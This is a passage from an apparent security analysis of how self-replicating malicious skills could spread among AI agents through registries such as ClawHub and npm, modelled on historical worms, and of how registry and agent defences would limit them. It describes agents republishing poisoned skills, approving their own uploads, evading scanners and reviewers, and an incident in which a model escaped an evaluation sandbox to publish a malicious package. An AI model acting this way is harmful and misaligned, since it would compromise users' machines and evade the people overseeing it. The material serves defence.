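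ClawHub's operator has little need for such methods, because it can see which listings and publishers have the most users. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that immunization works better the more defenders know about the whole network. Acquaintance immunization would be more useful inside a company whose engineers copy skills between hundreds of repositories. Its security team could ask a random sample of engineers which repository their last skill came from, then review and lock down those repositories first.

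### Patches that existed before the worms

On 18 June 2001, a month before Code Red's main outbreak, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited. The fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited came out six months before that worm, but many computers still lacked it, including some at Microsoft.

The outbreaks did not prompt quick patching either. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that most computers vulnerable to Code Red took 16 days to be fixed, and that thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. If infected computers had stayed infectious for one day, Code Red's K of 1.8 per hour would have given an R of 43, and 98% of computers would have needed the patch beforehand to prevent an outbreak. Voluntary patching rarely reaches that level. One contributor to a network operators' mailing list discussion, *Santa Fe city government computers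 knocked out by worm*, observed that administrators had completely eradicated the Morris worm, but that Code Red and Slammer were still around.

A skill worm might not exploit a flaw that anyone could patch, because agents are supposed to be able to read a skill's instructions, run commands and publish. The nearest equivalents to a patch are a stricter setting, a model that refuses to republish the skill, and a standing warning like the one that protected Claude Haiku 4.5 in the laboratory.

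### Reaction time and coverage

Because patches take days to write and install, Moore and colleagues studied how well defenders could contain a worm by blocking its traffic. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and each infected one sending 10 probes a second. They considered a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

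One study compared two ways to block a worm. Blacklisting, which ignores all traffic from a computer known to be infected, worked only if every network blocked each infected computer within 20 minutes. Content filtering, which blocks any traffic containing the worm's recognizable code, worked if it started within two hours of the first infection.

The 20-minute limit matches the threshold at R = 1. At 10 probes a second, an infected computer infects about 3 others per hour (K), or one about every 20 minutes. Each newly infected computer has to be blacklisted within that time, whereas one filter stops all copies of the worm. If every copy looked different, each would need its own filter, and filtering would be no better than blacklisting.

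Deleting skill listings one at a time resembles blacklisting, while blocking every upload that contains a known malicious script resembles filtering. Such a block would miss instructions that agents had reworded.

Those reaction times assume that every network takes part. With a two-hour reaction time and filters on the customer networks of 75% of Internet operators, the simulated worm infected over a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filters at just the 40 best-connected providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks. But a faster worm can spread through small gaps in coverage. When the simulated worm sent 100 probes a second, instant filtering by the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, although they covered 99.7% of the routes between operators.

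ClawHub's operator can block every download from its own registry, but not copies that developers exchange on GitHub. Suppose a worm causes 10% of its infections through such exchanges. If each infection causes three more on average (R = 3), a complete block on ClawHub cuts R to 0.3 and the worm dies out. If R is 15, the block cuts it only to 1.5 and the worm keeps spreading.

### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

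A patch could reach more computers if it spread like a worm, and in August 2003 somebody tried this. The Blaster worm was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Welchia, also called Nachi, entered computers through the same flaw. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Welchia tried to remove Blaster and download Microsoft's patch. It then restarted the computer and looked for others. According to Smarter MSP, a trade publication, Welchia's author had set it to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

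Welchia found its targets by sending pings, messages that check whether a computer is online, and it sent so many that networks stopped working. On 19 August, Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, wrote that the pings had effectively stopped all traffic on the university's network, which was also affected by a power cut. According to Smarter MSP, Welchia shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system, which Blaster had not infected, and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reports that in September the worm temporarily crippled the system that the US State Department used to screen visa applicants. The security company Symantec told ITWeb that the traffic was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

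Welchia did install patches, and according to the network operators' discussion, it sometimes replaced Blaster. But like any worm, it had to search for new hosts, and that searching caused much of the damage. Spreading faster to overtake Blaster would have created even more traffic. Welchia also restarted computers without their owners' permission, and nobody could recall it when it went wrong.

A self-publishing skill that removed a malicious one would also have to publish under people's names without their consent, and moderators would have to distinguish its copies from those of the original worm. Agents that reworded it might drop the removal instructions but keep the instruction to republish. A registry can already reach agents more safely through an ordinary update.

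### What each response does to a skill worm

| Response | Effect on the spread | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an entry | Lowers T | Installed copies, forks and copies under other names |
| Blocking a publisher | Removes all of one account's entries and prevents new ones | Installed copies and other accounts' entries |
| Revoking a credential | Stops an infected agent from publishing with it | The infection and any other credentials on the machine |
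| Recalling installed copies | Ends infections | Other changes that the skill made to the machine |
| Pushing a safe update | Ends infections as agents update | The same changes, and agents that don't update |

ClawHub's operator can hide, quarantine or remove listings, ban accounts and revoke their tokens, according to OpenClaw's guide *Moderation and Account Safety*. The guide describes no way to recall a skill from machines that have installed it.

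#### Blocking publishers

Blocking publishers works well against trojans from a few busy accounts. Two accounts published 569 (81%) of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*. One attacker's account listed 28 versions of a single auto-updater skill, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users*. But attackers can open new accounts. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of ClawHub, notes that the same skill may reappear under a new name or author.

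A self-publishing skill would be published from its victims' accounts, so a registry would have to block more accounts as the outbreak grew. These bans would also punish honest publishers and could hide their clean skills. Revoking the stolen token and restoring the last clean version would do less harm, provided the owner removes the worm before logging in again.

#### Deletion without a cure

After moderators delete an entry, the agents that installed it can publish replacements. In the high case, an infected agent's three entries cause an average of three infections for every day they are online, including in the average the 80% of agents that publish nothing. If moderators delete each entry after an hour, but infected agents immediately replace it and stay infected for a week, the entries are online for almost the whole week and R is about 21. If moderators also revoke the agent's credential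 when they delete the first copies, R falls to 0.125.

The figure of 21 is too high for most new listings, because each replacement would have to attract users from scratch. It is more realistic for a worm that keeps adding new versions to an established skill. Either way, a shorter T may raise m unless someone also stops the agent from publishing.

Removing the skill from the agent may not be enough either, since some skills, like devinism, also change the agent's standing instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell such changes from its owner's entries. Unit 42 found that some early malicious skills on ClawHub set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attackers after the owner removed the skill. Agents can also turn harmful material into skills of their own. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues deleted the records from which agents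 had learned such skills and found that 80% of the skills' effects persisted.

#### Reinfection from surviving copies

Cleaning an agent does not make it immune. In their epidemic model in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that a recovered agent can catch the same harmful behaviour again. Under the SIS equation, which also allows reinfection, a worm with R = 3 settles at 67% of agents. The same share would have to be immune to prevent the outbreak.

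Reinfection requires a surviving source, and deleting the original rarely removes every copy. The forks in the TrojanPony campaign stayed online after the original attacker's account disappeared from GitHub. Google runs a service that stores packages for the Go programming language, called modules, so that programmers can still build old software if a module's repository disappears. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) identified 2,289 malicious module versions from a 2025 campaign. The GitHub repositories for 74 of these were gone by June 2025, but Google's service still supplied all 74 versions in July.

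Bae and Yagemann also report that, in a much larger group of 1,586 versions whose repositories had gone by August, at least 99.4% had been available from Google's service in July. Some of those repositories may have disappeared only after the July test, so the smaller group is better evidence of survival. They did not measure how many developers installed the modules. After they reported the modules, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions.

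*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors of PyPI, the main Python registry. Skill directories that copy from GitHub could also keep a malicious skill after ClawHub deleted it, and an agent that searched one of them could still be infected.

### How long removal takes

npm often removes malicious versions of popular packages within hours. Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, gives a timeline for the nx attack of August 2025, which supplied stolen credentials for the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. The attackers published the malicious packages at 22:32 UTC, npm received a warning at 02:44, and it removed all affected versions within another hour. In those four to five hours, thousands of developers lost secrets. In March 2026 npm removed malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, within three hours. Google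 Cloud still had to help affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

Other attacks last longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on software packages, eight of which had a window of less than a week. A PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed up much longer, from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads by then, according to *CHASE* (2026).

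The few published times for detecting or removing skills are much longer than npm's. Liu and colleagues write that the 157 malicious skills in their study went undetected for about three months. The directories had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and removed the other ten later. Unit 42 found one ClawHub skill still available in mid-May 2026, although the security company JFrog had publicly identified it in March. After Unit 42 reported that skill and four others, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that had published them. AIR's harmless test skill was still available at least three months after AIR's report on it.

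These times may not be typical, because researchers can measure how long a malicious entry lasted only if somebody finds it, so the averages leave out attacks that are still undetected. Popular packages also have more users who might notice a problem, whereas many self-published copies would appear in obscure listings. In the high case, removal after five hours would give an R of about 0.6 if infected agents did not publish replacements. Removal after six weeks would let the worm reach nearly every agent it could infect.

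### Automatic updates

Automatic updates spread malicious versions and safe replacements equally fast. Willison (2025) warns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that people who automatically install new versions on release day are most at risk.

Suppose agents update a skill at random times, once every u days on average. If a malicious version is available for T days, the share of agents that install it is 1 − exp(−T/u). The figures in the table are for a malicious version that moderators remove after five hours and immediately replace with a safe one.

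| Average time between updates | Share of users infected | Time until 90% of infected agents have the safe version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19% | 2.3 days |
| 7 days | 2.9% | 16 days |
| 30 days | 0.7% | 69 days |

Slow updates look better here, even though they leave infected agents without the cure for weeks. A worm can steal a credential and publish copies within minutes, so curing an agent two days later may not prevent any new infections. The advantage shrinks if nobody notices the malicious version for a long time. After 60 days, 86% of the users who update monthly would have it. Slow updates also delay security fixes, and delays like that left many computers open to Slammer.

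Safe updates are most valuable at the end of an outbreak, when the registry has removed the malicious version but many agents still run it. The infected AsyncAPI extension, for example, stayed in use for almost a month until its developers released a clean version. Registries could avoid such delays by publishing a clean release with a higher version number whenever they remove a malicious one. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes removal only as preventing further downloads. Publishing a clean release would also reach existing users who update automatically.

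### Varied models and frameworks

Moore and colleagues thought the Internet was an ideal place for worms partly because so many computers ran the same software. Likewise, a skill that works on only one language model can infect only the agents that use that model. If the skill's R would be 3 when every agent used the model, the skill dies out when fewer than a third do. More than two-thirds of agents are then effectively immune, which matches the threshold formula.

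More often, a skill will work on several models but better on some than others. If models differ only in how easily they become infected, and agents mix at random, R is the average of the models' individual R values, weighted by each model's share of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses a next-generation matrix for the general case, in which models may also differ in how much they spread the worm and how quickly they recover.

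The paper did not measure R, but it tested how four models responded when they took over a harmful task that another agent had begun. They carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% during normal tasks. If a skill worm had the same success rates, and an R of 3 when all agents used the most vulnerable model, switching half of the agents to the most resistant model would lower R to 2.1, and switching all of them would lower it to 1.3. Using only the resistant model would therefore reduce spread more than using a mix, but if someone found an attack that worked on that model, every agent would be vulnerable at once.

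Variety also has drawbacks. A company that uses three agent frameworks has to install fixes for all three and test each skill on all of them, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one to get in. Many companies therefore choose a single model and framework. Agents may then vary from company to company but share the same software within each one, so a worm that dies out between companies could still spread through all the agents inside one.

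## Registry rules that reduce spread

A registry can make publishing harder, delay when others can install a new version, or check what the version contains. npm, which GitHub owns, has tried most of these rules since the first Shai-Hulud worm, so its record is the best evidence of how they work against stolen publishing credentials. ClawHub checks the publisher's token and holds back each release until it has been scanned.

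### npm's new rules and the waves that followed

npm began by trying to lower q, the chance that an infected host holds a usable credential. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that from mid-October new publishing tokens would expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most. The default had been 30 days, with no maximum. In November npm made new publishing tokens require two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone. But owners could switch this off for a token, so that build servers could go on publishing unattended.

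npm also had an older kind of token, called classic, that lasted indefinitely. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) gave 19 November as the day when these would stop working, but npm revoked them only on 9 December. The second Shai-Hulud wave hit npm on 24 November, between the two dates. No published count appears to show how many of the tokens it used were classic ones.

The 2026 waves also spread despite npm's 2FA rule. npm reset the tokens that skip 2FA after the May wave, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Owners could still create new ones, however, and in August ChainDrop spread by itself to 433 packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* found that the worm published with a stolen npm token only if the token could both change packages and skip 2FA. The 2FA rule therefore worked where it applied, but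 the worm spread using tokens that were exempt from it.

npm is closing that exception in two steps. Since the end of July 2026, tokens that skip 2FA can no longer create other tokens or change who maintains a package. They can still publish directly until about January 2027, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). After that, they will only be able to submit a version for a person to approve.

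The earlier rules may have helped even though later waves followed. Nobody knows how many stolen tokens ChainDrop had to discard, or how far it would have spread if all of them had worked.

### A person approves each release

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which is available for new and existing packages. A new version goes into a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) presents this approval as proof that a person was present for every release, including those from automated systems.

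Requiring owners to approve new versions lowers q, because a worm with a credential that can only add versions to the queue can't publish them without approval. R was 3 in the earlier high case, and it would fall to 0.15 if owners mistakenly approved one malicious version in 20.

Requiring approval for uploads works only if the infected agent cannot give that approval. An agent that controls its owner's browser and can read the 2FA codes on the same computer might approve its own upload. GitHub recommends approving from a trusted device, which here would have to be one the agent cannot operate. The owner also has to look at what is in the queue. Likhith found that ChainDrop's attackers hid their changes to keyv among routine version updates and added a test that made the malicious part look intentional. Someone who approves dozens of releases a week could easily miss that.

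Staged publishing is optional, and InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes its adoption as uneven. It takes a maintainer of one package a few seconds per release, but it is a burden for someone who maintains hundreds. On ClawHub, it would also defeat the purpose of having an agent publish skills unattended, though an owner could approve a day's releases together.

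Checks at registration do not reliably stop agents from opening their own accounts. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which the isolation around a cybersecurity evaluation failed. Still treating its environment as a simulation, the model Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI despite the registry's e-mail and phone checks and published a malicious package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A skill that could get its host agents to register accounts and publish in this way would not need their owners' credentials to spread, although its copies would start on new accounts with no users.

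### Short-lived credentials limited to one package

A credential that expires quickly is less likely to work when a worm finds it. When npm revoked classic tokens, it also shortened developers' login sessions to two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Within days it extended the limit to 12 hours because so many users were struggling with it.

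Suppose a developer logs in once a month and each login lasts 12 hours. A worm that arrives at a random moment and acts at once has a 1 in 60 chance of finding a working login. If it stays on the machine for a week, the chance rises to about 1 in 4, because the developer may log in during that time. Short logins therefore work much better against a worm that owners remove quickly.

Temporary credentials help less on build servers, where the credential exists while infected code is running. The TanStack attackers took a temporary credential this way, and Unit 42 found that ChainDrop could extract temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub's build machines.

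Limiting each credential to one package lowers m, the number of entries a worm can poison per credential. In the high case m was 3, so this alone would reduce R to 1. In the example with one popular publisher per thousand agents, R would fall from 2.1 to 0.24, because the worm would poison one of that publisher's skills instead of ten. Both results assume that the worm finds only one credential per machine, so the limit doesn't help a developer who keeps ten single-package tokens in the same folder.

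These changes took up honest publishers' time. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, reports that people with dozens or hundreds of packages had to replace tokens repository by repository, and that some users had to log in every two hours just to install private packages. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that the changes could disrupt release systems that followed GitHub's earlier advice.

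### Publishing only from an approved build system

With trusted publishing, a maintainer specifies which build system may release a package to npm. For each release, npm verifies the build system's identity and issues a temporary credential for that package, so nobody has to store a token. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the most important step against these attacks.

Trusted publishing removes one source of credentials from developers' computers, but it may also let anyone who can change the code or the release settings publish. In September 2026, an attacker who could push to one project's main branch altered its release process and published malware through it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malicious version was the latest one for almost 36 minutes. ChainDrop's attackers had used the same route for keyv. Zero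 Hunt's *IronWorm npm* describes a worm, disclosed in June, that used trusted publishing to spread from package to package.

The rule could even raise q for coding agents. Few of them need an npm token, but many push code every day, and under trusted publishing, permission to push may be enough to release a package. GitHub addresses this by combining the two rules, so that the build system can only submit a version and a person must approve it.

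Trusted publishing is also awkward to set up. In January 2026, Gooding reported that it worked with only a few build services and could not publish a package's first version. Maintainers had to configure each package by hand on npm's website. The OpenJS Foundation did not recommend trusted publishing for critical projects at the time.

### Limits on bursts of publication

Limiting how many packages one account can update in a day also lowers m. In Likhith's list of ChainDrop's victims, six namespaces had 385 of the 433 packages that the worm infected by itself. If each namespace had belonged to one account with a limit of ten packages a day, the worm could have infected at most 108 on the first day, a quarter of the actual number.

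A publishing limit would reduce R less if the worm chose the packages with the most users, as the first Shai-Hulud did. It would also hinder projects that release many packages together. TanStack's 42 affected packages came from a single project, and a legitimate release could easily include as many. A registry could let such projects apply for a higher limit, but their accounts are also the most useful to a worm.

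A per-account publishing limit would also slow the bulk uploads of skill trojans that *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports on ClawHub, but only until the attackers opened more accounts. It would constrain a worm more, because a worm needs a new victim for each extra account.

Nicholas Zakas, who created the widely used JavaScript tool ESLint, has proposed a more selective approach, similar to how banks handle card fraud. Gooding reports that Zakas wants npm to look for unusual behaviour, such as a release from an unfamiliar location, and ask for further verification. Most honest releases would then go through without delay. A self-publishing skill would be harder to spot this way because it publishes from the owner's usual machine.

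npm already freezes some accounts for a different reason. If the owner of a high-impact account changes their e-mail address or uses a 2FA recovery code, the account cannot publish for 72 hours. This gives a victim time to recover a hijacked account, so it may prevent the first infection. It does not lower R for a worm that uses tokens already on the machine, because such a worm has no need to change the account.

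### Cooldowns

A cooldown is a waiting period after a version is published, before others install it. Fewer agents then fetch a malicious version before it is removed, which lowers the combined effect of f and T. Schneider describes cooldown settings in npm and in two alternative installers, pnpm and Yarn, which introduced theirs in September 2025. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, has waited three days by default since July 2026, but it still proposes security fixes immediately.

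AWS calculates that a one-day wait would have protected users from every recent attack on its list, but those attacks were all discovered within hours. Waiting a week makes almost no difference against a package that goes unnoticed for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

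#### Why someone has to inspect the version

In the high case, where R is 3, ten new agents fetch each poisoned entry during its one day online. If every agent waited three days before installing anything new, none would install an entry that a security company inspected on its first day and the registry then removed.

A three-day cooldown doesn't make an entry less dangerous if nobody inspects it during that time. Suppose the registry's operators learn of the problem only after ten agents have fetched the entry and one of their owners has complained. The entry reaches ten agents with or without the cooldown, so R stays at 3 and each generation just takes three days longer.

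More generally, let w be the share of agents that wait, and s the share of malicious entries that inspectors catch on the first day. The entries they catch reach only the agents that do not wait, while the others still reach ten agents each. In this example,

R = 3(1 − ws)

| Agents that wait | Entries that inspectors catch | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 3 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.84 |
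| 100% | 90% | 0.3 |

Even if every agent waits, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of the malicious entries to bring R below 1. The value of w in practice is uncertain. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how many projects use the cooldown feature or how they configure it.

#### Waiting at the registry instead

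The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the malicious version first. This criticism is fair if victims find the malware, but weaker if scanners do, as they did with ChainDrop. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged malicious versions within minutes of each release, without relying on user reports.

The essay's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every release for a while. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue makes w equal to 1 without anyone changing a setting, and scanners can examine the release while it waits. But urgent fixes wait too, unless the registry makes exceptions and has people to judge them.

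ClawHub briefly holds new releases until its automated checks are complete. A fixed one-day wait would also give outside researchers time to inspect releases, if they could see them in the queue. However, skill authors would have to wait a day even to correct a typo.

### Faster reporting and removal

Detecting a malicious version lowers T only if the registry acts on the detection. StepSecurity began flagging ChainDrop's releases about five minutes after the infected version of keyv appeared, but that version remained the default for about 100 minutes. If npm had suspended it after ten minutes, T would have been a tenth as long.

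npm could let a few trusted companies trigger an automatic suspension. Their mistakes would then take honest packages offline, and a suspended version of something as popular as keyv could break thousands of builds. A short suspension that leaves the previous version available would do less damage than deletion, and a person could review it within the hour.

Slow reporting can also leave victims unaware that they need to clean up. The security company CloudSEK investigated the September attack described by Mascellino and found no public advisory about it 11 days later, even though the malware's servers had kept responding after the package was withdrawn.

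### Scanning

A scanner lowers R by preventing copies from going live or by shortening T. The published tests of skill scanners give very different results.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner did best among those that count alerts, but it flagged more than half of the harmless skills. Adding a small language model to it made it miss more malicious skills and flag more harmless ones. Another scanner raised more alerts on the average harmless skill than on the average malicious one.

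In a smaller test, described in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that they use or might install. They read all 276 serious alerts it raised and found seven accurate warnings about risky settings but nothing malicious. The scanner also caught nine of the ten malicious skills they planted.

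*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports much better results for its own scanner, SkillFortify, which raised no false alarms. But the researchers generated the harmless skills themselves, and they acknowledge that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
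|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| SkillSpector | 9 of 10 (90%) | 41 of 107 (38%) |
| SkillFortify | 250 of 270 (93%) | 0 of 270 (0%) |

False alarms matter so much because malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 30 skills in a registry of 10,000 are malicious, about the share that the largest audits found. With Cisco's error rates, the scanner would catch 27 of them and flag almost 5,500 harmless skills. Only about one in 200 flagged skills would be malicious. No registry could block every flagged skill, and moderators would soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

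Combining scanners does not solve this, because they often flag different skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least two scanners flagged 2,370 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. A registry that blocks every skill flagged by any scanner will block many honest publishers, but requiring all five to flag a skill will block almost no skills.

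#### What a detection rate means for a worm

A scanner with an independent 91% chance of catching each copy would cut R from 3 to about 0.26. But copies of a worm resemble each other, so a scanner that misses the first will probably miss the rest. An outbreak on ClawHub could begin only with a skill that had already passed the scan. The scanner's average detection rate is therefore a better guide to how many worms would fail at the start than to how fast a successful one would spread. If agents reworded the copies, some would be easier to detect than others, and only those that passed the scan would spread.

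Scanners also do badly on content they were not designed to examine. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners, including Cisco's and SkillFortify, on 36 skills whose harmful content was outside the text and code that such tools mainly analyse. No scanner flagged more than four of the skills. Most of the alerts were for material that also appeared in the clean versions of the same skills, so even the few detections were largely accidental.

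npm's scan of new versions failed to block the old worm that returned in September 2026, even though a known worm should be easier to catch because the scanner can look for files it has seen before.

#### Changes after review and harm split between skills

AIR's test skill passed its marketplace's review because it contained nothing harmful. Hoppe explains that it relied on outside content that AIR controlled and changed after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a similar demonstration from January 2026, in which a skill used a software package without specifying a version. A malicious version of the package could appear months later without any change to the skill's own files. No scanner could have found the harm at review because it did not exist yet.

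A registry could require skills to name exact versions of the packages they use, which would take skill authors almost no effort, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Instructions hosted outside the registry are harder to deal with, because many legitimate skills refer to online documentation, and a copy stored in the registry would soon be out of date. Repeated scans would help only if they examined the linked material as well as the skill.

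An attack can also be split between skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* points out that a harmless-looking skill can lead an agent to install a second, openly malicious one. A scanner that judges each listing separately may approve the first and mistake the second for a security researcher's tool. To catch the pair, the registry would have to follow references between skills, including references to skills it does not host.

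### Signatures and provenance attestations

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a package version was built. For an npm package, it typically names the code repository, the exact state of the code and the build process. If users refuse versions that lack an attestation, they lower e for a worm that has only a stolen token, because the worm cannot produce an attestation with the token alone.

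When attackers published malicious versions of axios by hand in March 2026, the missing attestation was the clearest warning sign. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ChainDrop's first packages gave no such warning because GitHub's build system had signed their attestations. Those attestations correctly named the source code that the attackers had changed.

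According to Cross, the October worm in the Tensorlake package could create valid attestations for the infected packages it published under a victim's name. Everything in such an attestation can be true, including the project name and the build system, because the worm uses the victim's real permissions. CloudSEK described this limitation after the September attack, noting that provenance shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source can be trusted.

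After an attack, investigators can still use the records to identify the malicious code change, which lets them work out when the attackers got in and which releases are affected.

Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as many Linux distributions require. InfoQ reports that npm has declined to add this for a decade, saying it would deter contributors. Required signing might have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, since the malicious changes to keyv were unsigned. But a signature is no more trustworthy than a stolen token if the signing key is on an infected computer. One participant in the debate argued that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and releases take longer to reach users. A registry that lets almost anyone publish immediately would lack both protections, even if every skill were signed.

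### Version pins and Plugin4Shell

A pin makes an agent install one particular version and ignore later ones. It lowers f for a worm that spreads through updates, because agents with pins do not fetch the new version. For code on GitHub, the pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact state of the files and changes if anyone changes a file.

Users who don't pin a version get whatever the publisher uploaded last. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin from an unpinned source fetches the current contents of its repository, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

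Pinning plugins to reviewed versions did not protect users from Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR made public on 17 September 2026. It affected four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the versions that marketplaces had approved and pinned, but never checked that they had received them. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Where automatic updates were on, this could happen without any action by the user.

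This flaw would have restored the f that pinning was supposed to remove for a worm. A stolen credential for a popular plugin would have reached careful users as well as careless ones. AIR demonstrated the flaw with its own test attacks, and its estimate of "millions of agents" affected refers to vulnerable agents, not infected ones. AIR also sells a marketplace that it advertises as unaffected.

The fix was a simple check. After downloading the files, the agent calculates which version it has and stops if it is not the pinned version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The check was missing from the agent, so marketplaces could offer only partial protection, for example by accepting plugins from fewer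 hosting services.

ClawHub's pins are less exposed to this problem because its published versions cannot change and the registry supplies the files itself. Agents should still verify what they download. A pin also doesn't prevent changes to outside pages that a skill instructs the agent to read, and an agent pinned to an infected version will keep it after other agents have received the safe one.

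## Agent settings that reduce spread

Registry rules do not protect an agent that gets its skills elsewhere, such as from a colleague's repository. Owners can also reduce spread by making it harder for a malicious skill to take over an agent, which lowers e, or by preventing an infected agent from publishing, which lowers q. OpenClaw and Claude Code already offer most of the necessary settings, but several are off by default.

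### Keeping publishing credentials away from the agent

An agent cannot publish without a credential, so the simplest control is to keep publishing credentials away from agents. In the earlier high case, 20% of infected agents held a usable credential and R was 3. R would fall below 1 if fewer than 6.7% held one.

This is a minor inconvenience for owners who publish skills themselves. They can log in to ClawHub from a separate user account or another computer without removing anything the agent needs. They also have to keep the agent out of any browser where they are logged in to GitHub, because it might otherwise approve a new ClawHub login.

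Coding agents are harder to separate from their credentials because many of them push code all day. An owner can instead lower m by giving the agent a credential that works for only one repository.

### Approval by the owner

Asking the owner before installing a skill lowers e, and asking before publishing one lowers q. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for commands that run on the owner's machine. The strictest blocks all commands, and the loosest, "full", runs them without asking. The other three run only commands on a list, ask the owner about unlisted ones, or send unlisted ones to a second model for review.

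Owners turn approvals off because the prompts interrupt their work. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports on GitHub of problems with OpenClaw's approval system. One owner had spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before switching to a looser setting. At ten seconds per prompt, that is 120 to 180 prompts a day, and the owner could easily approve a malicious upload by mistake. In another report, choosing to always allow one harmless command also permanently approved the whole shell.

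Owners could avoid most of these interruptions by approving a list of everyday commands in advance and leaving the publishing program off it, so that OpenClaw still asks before each upload. The list would also have to leave out general-purpose tools such as Python, because a script can contact a registry directly, but few coding agents could work under that restriction.

Having a model review commands is a compromise. In the "auto" mode that OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces, the reviewer can allow a low-risk command once, and it refers anything uncertain to the owner. OpenClaw lists the command, the folder and some technical details as what the reviewer receives, but not the owner's original request. Without that request, the reviewer may be unable to tell an upload the owner wanted from one caused by a skill's instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions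 that go beyond the user's request. However, it trusts the code repositories that were set up for the project when the session began, so it may offer less protection against a skill that spreads through them. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's mode does not guarantee safety, and no published test appears to show how often either reviewer would stop a self-publishing skill.

### Lists of permitted skills

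A company can restrict its agents to skills that someone has reviewed. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes an optional install policy, a program the owner chooses that runs after OpenClaw downloads a skill but before it is installed. The program can allow the skill, block it or ask for confirmation.

If the policy allows only skills on a reviewed list, e is close to zero for a worm that publishes new entries. The policy gives less protection against a worm that updates a skill already on the list, unless the list names exact versions. Someone has to review every skill and every update, and agents can no longer pick up a new skill mid-task. A company with a security team might accept this, but few people with a personal AI assistant would.

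### Limits on outbound connections

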